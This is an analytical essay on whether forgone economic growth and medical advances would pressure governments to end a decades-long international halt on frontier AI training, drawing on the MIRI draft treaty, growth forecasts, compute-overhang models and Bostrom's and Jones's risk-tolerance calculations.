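# Forgone economic gains as pressure to end a long AI halt

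## What a decades-long AI halt would stop and what it would cost

Some researchers want governments to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the large training runs that produce them. The most far-reaching proposal is a halt, an enforced international stop to training more capable general AI, intended to last for decades. Its advocates fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. No government has tried such a halt.

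A country taking part in a halt would forgo any benefits of further AI progress, such as extra output or new medical treatments. Over decades that could become a large loss, and the people who bear it might press their government to let training resume. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the slower arrival of AI's benefits among the drawbacks of the halt they favour. They say public disapproval could make a long moratorium unachievable, and they leave open what would make one robust to domestic political change. They note that it would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a change of president.

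### Why the halt would last decades

The best-known advocates of a long halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. The argument rests on the state of alignment research, which tries to give AI systems goals compatible with human survival. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI model until it performs well, and nobody can yet read a goal off those numbers with confidence or put one in by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers can't find the right method by trial and error, as people do in most fields, because one failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone who might have learned from it.

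Nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) grant in their draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They favor a longer one because five years might not be enough, and because leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment proved easier than expected. They also expect governments to need years to address problems that would remain after alignment was solved, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

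AI companies such as Anthropic hope to solve alignment faster by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the companies were much more cautious than they are now. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People who expect automated alignment research to succeed within a few years have little reason to accept a thirty-year halt.

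Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to last decades so that biotechnology has time to produce people considerably more intelligent than today's researchers. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they set out this aim and reject a permanent ban. They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that some rogue actor would get round the rules, and they do not want humanity to stand still. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the same supplement, argues that human scientists, like the alchemists, cannot reliably tell a working solution from one that merely feels like it works. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting ideas to work that don't. A large number of such people would then need years or decades to work on the problem,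 so Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan cannot run alongside an AI race.

Human biology limits how soon genetically enhanced researchers could start work during a halt. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 essay in favour of engineering the genes of future children, gives a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while the children grow up. A reader's comment on the forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* gives 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child works as a researcher. Under another post, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an enthusiastic commenter guesses that the technology will be ready in perhaps five to eight years. Together, the two comments imply that the first enhanced researchers would start work 25 to 33 years into a halt that began today, and they would still have to do the research. Enhancing adults would avoid the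 wait for children to grow up, but according to the FAQ, that route would probably also take decades without an enormous project behind it, because each experiment on an adult brain would last months or years and nobody yet knows which intervention would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would succeed. They recommend looking into several other routes and say that people who dislike human enhancement can still support the ban. The schedule still matters politically, because the costs of a halt would start decades before its main benefit. If economic pressure ended the halt after fifteen years, the world would have gained fifteen years of ordinary safety research but no enhanced researchers.

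### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes a specific form of halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. This kind of legal limit is called a training-compute threshold and is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on a computer.

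| Training run | Rule under the draft | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, methods from an approved list only | Up to two years on the same 16 chips |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 |
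| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | A tenth of the limit for a new model |

The agreement would limit new models to less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had done so by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. New models could still be better than older ones of the same size, because training methods have improved.

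A limit on computation would not hold for decades on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, which a single H100 chip could perform in under ten hours. They would therefore also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread over unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making such chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The research limits add to the cost of a halt, since without them a country could use better methods to recover some of what it gave up by limiting computation.

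Existing models would remain in use. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using the openly released ones. Companies could keep running their older models on chips in monitored facilities. Whether governments could allow this depends on when the halt begins. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running, but models have improved considerably since then. If companies train one that can automate much of AI research before a halt begins, governments would have to control its use too, and people would lose tools they already relied on.

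Scher and colleagues concede in their introduction that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They do not quantify these losses there. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries greater risks.

### Forgone gains and adjustment losses

These concessions mix two kinds of loss that have quite different politics. A forgone gain is a benefit that would have arrived without the halt. For example, a more capable model might have helped chemists find a new drug in the twelfth year, but under the halt no patient would know to ask for that drug. An adjustment loss is the loss of something people already have when the halt begins, such as a job. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may leave technical experts unemployed, and they estimate that the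 leading AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. A researcher who lost a job this way would know when it happened and which law caused it.

Adjustment losses come at the start. Under the draft, states would have 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips and bring it into a declared facility, and companies would have to give up their largest training runs. With time, most of the people who lost jobs would find other work, and investors would write off their losses. Forgone gains start close to zero, because the models people already use would still work, and they grow as the world falls further behind where it would have been without the halt. After twenty years they could far exceed the initial losses, but they could also stay modest if progress in AI would have stalled anyway.

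People mostly don't see forgone gains. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying or preventing life-saving drugs than it saves by keeping dangerous ones off the market. This is their opinion, and they offer no measurement to support it. But if they are right, the FDA has denied Americans a very large gain for decades, and Americans have not abolished the agency.

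The two kinds of loss overlap in share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect later. Shareholders would therefore take a loss in the first week of a halt for some of the gains forgone in its second decade.

### What it would take for a forgone gain to end a halt

A halt could end for reasons that have little to do with its cost, such as researchers solving alignment or a government concluding that a rival was cheating. Forgone economic gains could end it only if four conditions hold.

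1. The gain is real. Frontier AI would have raised output or produced treatments, and by more than existing models and narrow AI (AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures) could deliver during the halt. The evidence here comes from economic models of AI and growth, and from estimates of what AI adds to medical research.
2. People notice it. Voters would have to miss something they never had. Surveys and experiments on how people judge invisible costs bear on this.
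3. Someone organises around it. The likeliest candidate is a concentrated interest, a small group with a large stake each in a policy. Data on the investors, workers and regions that depend on frontier AI show who might organise, and the lobbying over AI restrictions already tried shows who has.
4. It outweighs the perceived danger in a political decision. Earlier technology bans are the closest evidence, along with surveys on how much risk people would accept in exchange for medical advances.

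A halt could survive enormous losses if any one of these four conditions failed. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect the second to fail. They write in the same supplement that most people would not feel a ban on AI research and development, and that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". They also think that society is mostly not clamouring for the developments it would miss. This seems plausible for the early years, but it is harder to be confident about the twentieth. They grant that people do clamour for life-saving medical technology, which is one reason they would let medical AI continue under oversight.

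Adjustment losses could make up for some of the lack of complaint about forgone gains. A chip company that loses orders in the first year would notice the loss directly, and it already has lawyers and lobbyists. It may find it more persuasive to talk about cures that the halt has prevented than about its own lost revenue. An industry could in this way supply the organisation that the third condition requires, on behalf of patients and consumers who hadn't noticed what they were missing.

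The fourth condition is about a decision at a particular moment, so past losses matter less to it than one might expect. A government that considers leaving the halt in its twentieth year cannot recover the gains it missed in the previous nineteen. It can obtain only the value of resuming, which is what the country would gain from that day onward by ending the halt. That value may be small even for a country that has missed a great deal, for instance if rebuilding its AI industry would take many years.

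Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to make this value hard for any one country to capture. Either the United States or China could veto a looser threshold. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then resumed prohibited training, it would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. Pressure in Washington therefore could not lawfully bring back frontier AI unless Beijing agreed. The book's version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is easier to loosen, because a majority on a council of 15 states could approve a change to the thresholds. Neither agreement can stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences of defying it. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued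 its weapons programme under sanctions.

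## How fast forgone output would accumulate

A halt meant to last thirty years gives a small difference in economic growth time to become a large difference in income. Suppose that output grows 2% a year under the halt, and that with continued frontier AI it would have grown by 2% plus d percentage points. After t years, output without the halt would be higher by the factor

((1.02 + d) / 1.02)^t

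with one point entered as 0.01. The 2% includes whatever people gain from AI that stays legal, so d covers only what new frontier models would add.

Economists disagree about AI's effect on growth by a factor of more than a hundred. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make the US economy nearly 3% larger by 2055, or about 0.1 points of extra growth a year over thirty years (Arnon 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, forecasts in his central case that labour productivity growth will rise by about 1 point, from 1.5% a year to about 2.5% (冯, July 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). The research institute Epoch AI has run simulations in which growth passes 20% a year (Potlogea and Ho 2025, *AI and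 explosive growth redux*).

| Extra growth without the halt (d) | Output gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Total missed in 30 years, as a multiple of GDP at the start | Forecasts near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.7 | Arnon |
| 1 point | 5.0% | 10% | 34% | 7.6 | Furman, quoted by 冯 |
| 5 points | 27% | 61% | 320% | 60 | Potlogea and Ho report higher rates |

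A gap of 3% after three decades is about a year and a half of ordinary growth, and few people would notice it. A gap of 34% would put the country about fifteen years behind. Most of the lost output in that case would come late. With growth one percentage point lower each year, the country would lose output worth about 0.6 times its starting GDP in the first decade and 4.7 times in the third.

### Why the forecasts disagree

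The cautious forecasts use a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu. It multiplies the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect by the cost saving on those tasks. According to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of less than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Arnon applies the same formula but counts 40% of the economy as exposed to AI, against Acemoglu's 20%. Both use the same ratings of job tasks, and they differ mostly over tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu leaves these out, while Arnon includes them at a weight of 70%. Arnon assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the exposed work, saving 25% of the labour cost at first and 40% in later decades. On these assumptions, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points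 in 2032 and fades to less than 0.04 points once most of the firms that can use AI are using it. The US Congressional Budget Office's estimate is similar. In February 2026 it projected that AI would add 0.1 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to the think tank Third Way.

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes an intermediate scenario in which economists assumed productivity would grow 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the last decade, which makes d about 0.7. If employment stayed full, the US federal deficit in 2035 would be 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%. A finance ministry would therefore have a reason to count the cost of a halt even if voters never noticed it.

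Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI as a workforce that can grow as fast as people can build computers. In its simulations, companies invest in chips and research, which lets them train systems that can do a larger share of all economic tasks. These systems work alongside people and raise output, part of which pays for more chips. Arnon instead treats AI as a tool that makes certain tasks cheaper, so growth goes back to normal when adoption is complete.

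In Epoch AI's GATE model, economic growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The model accounts for the sceptics' objection that output depends on many tasks together, so the ones AI can't do would hold back the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. When Potlogea and Ho reduced investment and assumed that workers never moved to other tasks after AI took over theirs, growth was 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. Ten years at that rate would leave the world economy about two and a half times as large as ten years at 2%.

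Epoch AI doesn't present these figures as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default growth rate of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than it did. Epoch AI assumes that software can replace human labour in every task without robots, which exaggerates growth. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which understates growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also treats work as a fixed set of tasks, with no new ones appearing as AI takes over the old ones.

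GATE seems better as evidence that very large gains are possible if AI can replace most labour than as evidence about when this will happen. Potlogea and Ho reject near-certainty in either direction. The table's 5-point row is therefore hard to rule out, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability. None of these forecasts subtracts anything for the risk of extinction.

### What AI has added so far

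AI's measured contribution to the economy up to late 2026 is small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Companies imported most of the equipment, and imports do not add to US GDP.

Furman's estimate covers the extra demand from orders to builders and suppliers and from shareholders who spent more because they felt richer. It leaves out productivity gains, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large". In a halt, the 0.6% would therefore belong mainly with the adjustment losses, because people already have it and could lose it quickly. If the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's simulation implies that growth would be about half a point lower in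 the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Other investment might offset some of the loss, because the boom has pushed up interest rates, and private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

Economists read the productivity data differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects from AI so far and think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that the data for 2024 and 2025 showed no AI miracle, and that the picture got worse in 2026. By contrast, aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI gains in US data that statisticians had revised upwards by March 2026. Furman guessed in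 July that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

Half a point over six or seven years would be in line with the 0.1-point row of the table. It is weak evidence about the next thirty years, though, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to get large gains from it. Some others are less productive because they have hired people to experiment with AI and the experiments haven't produced results yet.

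### How much of the gain needs new models

Because existing models would stay in use, a halt would forgo only the gains that depend on better models. Baily, Byrne and colleagues note that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. According to Arnon, 40% to 50% of workers use a major new technology by the end of its first decade, and adoption continues more slowly in the second. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so adoption would continue for years after a halt that began now. Furman told the July seminar that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, which leaves room for gains even if the models never improve again.

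Arnon's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain from AI would survive a halt. The long-run gain is the share of GDP affected multiplied by the cost saving. Arnon expects the share to rise from 10% to 15% and the saving on labour from 25% to 40%, which would make the economy 3.7% larger by 2075. If a halt held the saving at 25% and changed nothing else, the gain would be about 2.3%, or about 1.5% if it also held the share at 10%. The higher figure is probably closer, since the share rises partly because exposed industries such as software grow faster than others, and a halt would not necessarily stop that. Even 2.3% may be too low, because the 25% saving comes from studies of tools such as ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, and companies already have much better models.

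In GATE, existing models contribute very little. By default, Epoch AI assumes that AI could automate 20% of tasks only after a training run equivalent to about 10^30.5 operations, some 60,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. Letting a finished model reason for longer can make up for a factor of about 300, so an economy that stopped training new models at the start of 2025 would have remained about 200 times short. Epoch AI has only weak evidence for these settings, but under them GATE's enormous growth rates depend on training much larger models.

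The published forecasts therefore need different corrections before they can be used as d. A cautious forecast overstates the cost of a halt, perhaps by a factor of two or more, because existing models would deliver much of the gain even during a halt. A halt would prevent almost all growth on the scale that GATE projects. There is no breakdown of Furman's one point into the gains that existing models would deliver and those that a halt would prevent.

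A halt might improve AI services at first, because companies could use their research chips to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier lab that uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers and the rest for research. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of computing power and of model quality. If the lab stopped all research and used all its computing power to serve customers, the customers would be better off than under continued development for about the first 13 months. After that, the better models they had forgone would be worth more to them than the extra computing power. The scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and assumes that AI improves very fast from then on. If progress were slower, the early benefit would last longer.

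### The value of resuming

The same arithmetic gives the value of resuming. Suppose a government ends the halt after s years. By some later year T, the economy will have grown at 2% a year for s years and at 2% plus d for the remaining T − s. Waiting one more year would have replaced one of the faster years with a slower one and changed nothing else. Resuming a year sooner therefore multiplies income in year T by (1.02 + d)/1.02, an increase of about d. This increase does not depend on how long the halt has already lasted.

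If d is one percentage point, the country's income could have been about 5% higher without the halt in its fifth year, and 28% higher in its twenty-fifth. In either year, resuming a year sooner would add about 1% to later income. This gain grows in money terms with the economy, at 2% a year, but stays constant as a share of income. A government that resumed and faced an election four years later could point to an economy about 4% larger than under a continued halt.

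If everyone expects the halt to end on a fixed date, the economic incentive to leave early shrinks as that date approaches. Resuming five years into a thirty-year halt would bring 25 extra years of faster growth and raise income in year thirty by 28%. Resuming after twenty-five years would raise it by 5%. This decline matters for the plan to wait for enhanced researchers, who would only start work around year 25. In an open-ended halt, the incentive would not shrink in this way, because people could always expect decades more of it.

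The result assumes that AI raises the growth rate permanently. In Arnon's forecast, most of the gain is a one-time rise in the level of income, spread over several decades. Resuming a year sooner would bring each step of that rise forward by a year. Later income would be at most about 0.2% higher, and the advantage would shrink to less than 0.04% as adoption finished. If resuming instead led to explosive growth of 12% a year rather than 2%, a one-year delay would reduce later income by about 10%. In either case, the pressure to resume depends on how much people expect from AI at the time. Past losses don't add to that pressure directly, but they could add to it indirectly if people took them as evidence of what AI would do next.

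### Compute overhang

The derivation also assumes that AI adds the same d points whenever development resumes. It might add much more after a long halt if computing power and methods build up in the meantime, creating a "compute overhang" that would allow a sudden jump in capability when the halt ends. A country could then catch up on some of the progress it had missed, and the value of resuming would grow with the length of the halt.

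In Gan's pacing model, quadrupling the computing power a lab puts into research doubles the speed of its progress. The lab's total computing power quadruples every year, whether or not it is training new models. A lab that would have needed half of its computing power to follow a development path therefore needs only one eighth to follow the same path after stopping for a year.

If the lab still spends half on research, it moves faster than it would have without the pause. Gan's equations imply that development that takes 18 months without a pause would take about 11 months after a one-year pause, one month after a five-year pause, and a day after a ten-year pause. The one-day figure is absurd, which suggests that the model shouldn't be extended to a halt of decades. Gan built it for pauses of about a year and took its numbers from another group's judgments.

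In the extreme case, a country catches up completely as soon as the halt ends. After thirty years with d at one percentage point, ending the halt would raise income by 34% almost immediately, compared with 4% after four years if there were no overhang. With full catch-up, a country that waited one more year would lose the whole gap for that year and nothing afterwards. Forgone output would accumulate into pressure in this case, because a politician could promise voters most of what they had missed, and that promise would become more attractive every year.

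Actual catch-up would be slower. Firms would need years to learn to use the new models, so output would lag well behind capability. Gan's assumption about chips is also doubtful over a long halt, because companies that could not train new models would have less reason to buy chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of computing hardware wears out each year, which would leave at most 5% of today's stock after ten years. A decades-long overhang would therefore depend on better chip designs and on factories that kept making chips for permitted uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict such designs partly for this reason.

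An overhang could also give a government a security argument for resuming. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have both paused, with one about six months behind. If the country behind began cheating at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it began after one year, during which computing power had kept growing, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Companies that wanted the halt to end for commercial reasons could argue that their country was becoming less safe as the halt continued.

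Banning research on algorithms would weaken all these effects. Training an AI model depends on effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If algorithms kept improving by the factor of three a year that Scher and colleagues cite, and computing power from chips quadrupled every year, effective compute would grow about 60-billion-fold in ten years. A fully successful ban on algorithm research would remove the algorithms' share of that growth, a factor of about 59,000, and leave about a million-fold growth from chips. Gan already assumes something like this, since the lab does no research on capabilities during its pause, so Gan's figures describe an overhang from chips alone.

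A ban on algorithm research would therefore not keep the value of resuming constant by itself, but combined with limits on chips it might come close. Researchers would restart roughly where they had stopped and would still have to find the methods that a decade of work would have produced. The ban would also raise d a little, so a country would forgo more output but be less tempted to leave the halt.

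Some people would probably evade such a ban. Carollo and colleagues point out that AI companies often find better methods through many small experimental training runs, and the draft treaty would leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored. Someone who found a better method that way could keep it secret until the halt ended.

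## Forgone medical advances and the risk people would accept

Forgone medical treatments seem more likely to make people angry than anything else a country would give up under a halt. Few people would notice an income 5% lower than it might have been, but a patient with a fatal disease knows they could die waiting for a delayed treatment. If superintelligence could cure ageing, some people might want it even at a substantial risk of human extinction. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a risk would be worth taking, and their main estimates range from 0.28% to 97%.

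### Life expectancy and the date of launch

The highest estimate comes from Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to extinction risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today, which is one moral view among several. Bostrom argues that these people are not safe without superintelligence either, since about 170,000 die every day and the rest will die within decades.

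Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

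The limit depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore also models the date. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a rate of one in forty. Life expectancy is highest if the world waits until the risk has fallen to

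(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The starting risk does not appear in this expression. It only affects how long the wait is.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 0.7 years | Wait 2.6 years |
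| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 21 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 5 years |
| Risk low enough to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

In Bostrom's model, waiting several decades is best only when the risk is very high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, the danger soon passes. If it starts lower and hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. Later versions of the model assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop AI quickly and pause for months or a few years just before deploying it. The MIRI draft would stop development much earlier, before such a system exists.

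Under these assumptions, which include an annual death rate of one in forty, 53% of the people alive today would die before a thirty-year halt ended. Even if the halt removed all the risk, launching now would give a higher life expectancy unless today's risk was above 51%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than that. If they are right, a successful halt would be worth the wait even for people who care only about their own lives.

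The model also overstates how many people would die during a halt. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. That is less than a third of the 2.5% used in the model. The rates differ because most deaths come in old age, while the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. At the actual rate, nearly a quarter of the people alive today would die during a thirty-year halt, and the break-even risk would fall from 51% to a little over 20%. If safety improved by 10% a year, launching today would make sense only at a risk below about 6%, compared with 19% in the table.

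### Who would want an earlier date

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live to see a later one. By the same formula, if safety improves by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait until the risk has fallen to 13%, while someone with five years left should want to launch at 65%.

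People may not follow their narrow self-interest. Bostrom points out that an old person may care about a grandchild who has more to lose, though the grandchild may want treatment for the grandparent. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Still, voters would keep moving from the patient group into the impatient one as they aged during a decades-long halt, and in most democracies older people are more likely to vote than younger people.

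A halt could also last longer because of who decides when to end it. If those people are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. Bostrom worries that a coordinated international body could put off superintelligence indefinitely for this reason.

Better medicine during the halt would make waiting less harmful for everyone. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fifty more years of safety research would then harm existing people no more than ten years of waiting does at current death rates. Such a treatment might come from the specialised medical AI that the MIRI draft would permit, and it would make the halt easier to sustain.

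### Why economists accept less risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher consumption. In the simplest version, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so this multiple rises towards ten.

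How long society should use AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, it is then worth using AI for 40 years and accepting a total risk of 33%, while consumption grows 55-fold. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start at all, because the growth rate is only five times the risk.

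Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower tolerance for risk. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI that raises growth to 30% but might kill everyone immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% if risk aversion is 1, and about 0.001% if it is 2.

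These results come partly from a ceiling on wellbeing. When risk aversion is above 1, even infinite wealth can only raise wellbeing to a certain level, and in the 0.28% case people today are already at 99.5% of it. This is because Growiec and Prettner set current consumption far above the level at which life is barely worth living. Their results imply that it is about 47,000 times as high, which would put that level at one dollar a year if they measured consumption in dollars. At that ratio, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Using Jones's value in their equations gives very different limits.

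| Risk aversion | Risk accepted in Growiec and Prettner | Same equations, with a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Most of the gap between 0.28% and the double-digit figures therefore comes from how much people value a year of life relative to consumption. The six-year figure seems more credible, since economists base it on the extra pay or spending that people accept in return for small risks of death. But those choices concern individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may be less willing to risk the whole species, because an individual who dies can leave descendants.

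Neither calculation so far includes medicine. Jones finds that if AI also lowers mortality, large extinction risks can be worth taking even at high levels of risk aversion. More money adds little to the well-being of someone who is already rich, but many more years of life may add a great deal. Those years can also be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away.

The remaining disagreement with Bostrom is about whose future counts. At a discount rate of 3%, the years beyond the first century or so hardly matter, and the 97% limit falls to 44%. Growiec and Prettner also count future generations. Bostrom treats extinction as a loss of 40 years per person on average, because everyone alive would have died anyway, while their planner treats it as the loss of the entire human future. If the population stayed the same size, longer lives would not increase the total number of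 years lived in that future, so the planner would have little reason to risk extinction for them.

None of these one-off choices allows for a pause that makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was optimal under some assumptions for which the original results had suggested no pause.

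### Objections to counting only life expectancy

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence, was alarmed by the timing paper. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and treats people as if they cared only about their own wellbeing. If people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, Häggström expects most would reject even 1% and think the question absurd. The paper also does not discuss consent, and Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

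A critic on an online forum made the point about future generations by asking readers to imagine killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Most people would consider the killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could have children.

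Even limited concern for future generations makes the best launch date considerably later. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy do best to launch after nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%. The loss to them is small because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum.

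Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves the view that counts future people to later work. Working out one moral view at a time is normal in philosophy. In reply to the forum critics, he added that the 97% figure is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that actively killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead. On the political point, he replied that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often too little even to foreigners alive today.

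That last reply seems right about how governments behave, but it supports an early launch less than it might appear to. Voters who care little about the distant future may still be horrified by a 20% chance that their own children will die. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that voters do not start from anything like Bostrom's calculation, though their answers might change if they were offered a cure for a relative's cancer.

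### What AI has delivered in medicine

The models assume that frontier AI would produce enormous medical gains. Results up to late 2026 are encouraging but much more modest. One of the most advanced cases is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of patients die within roughly two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

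Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI at two stages to develop rentosertib. One system searched data on diseased tissue and ageing for a protein that a drug might usefully block, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Another system designed a molecule to block TNIK. Chemists then made and tested the drug in the usual way.

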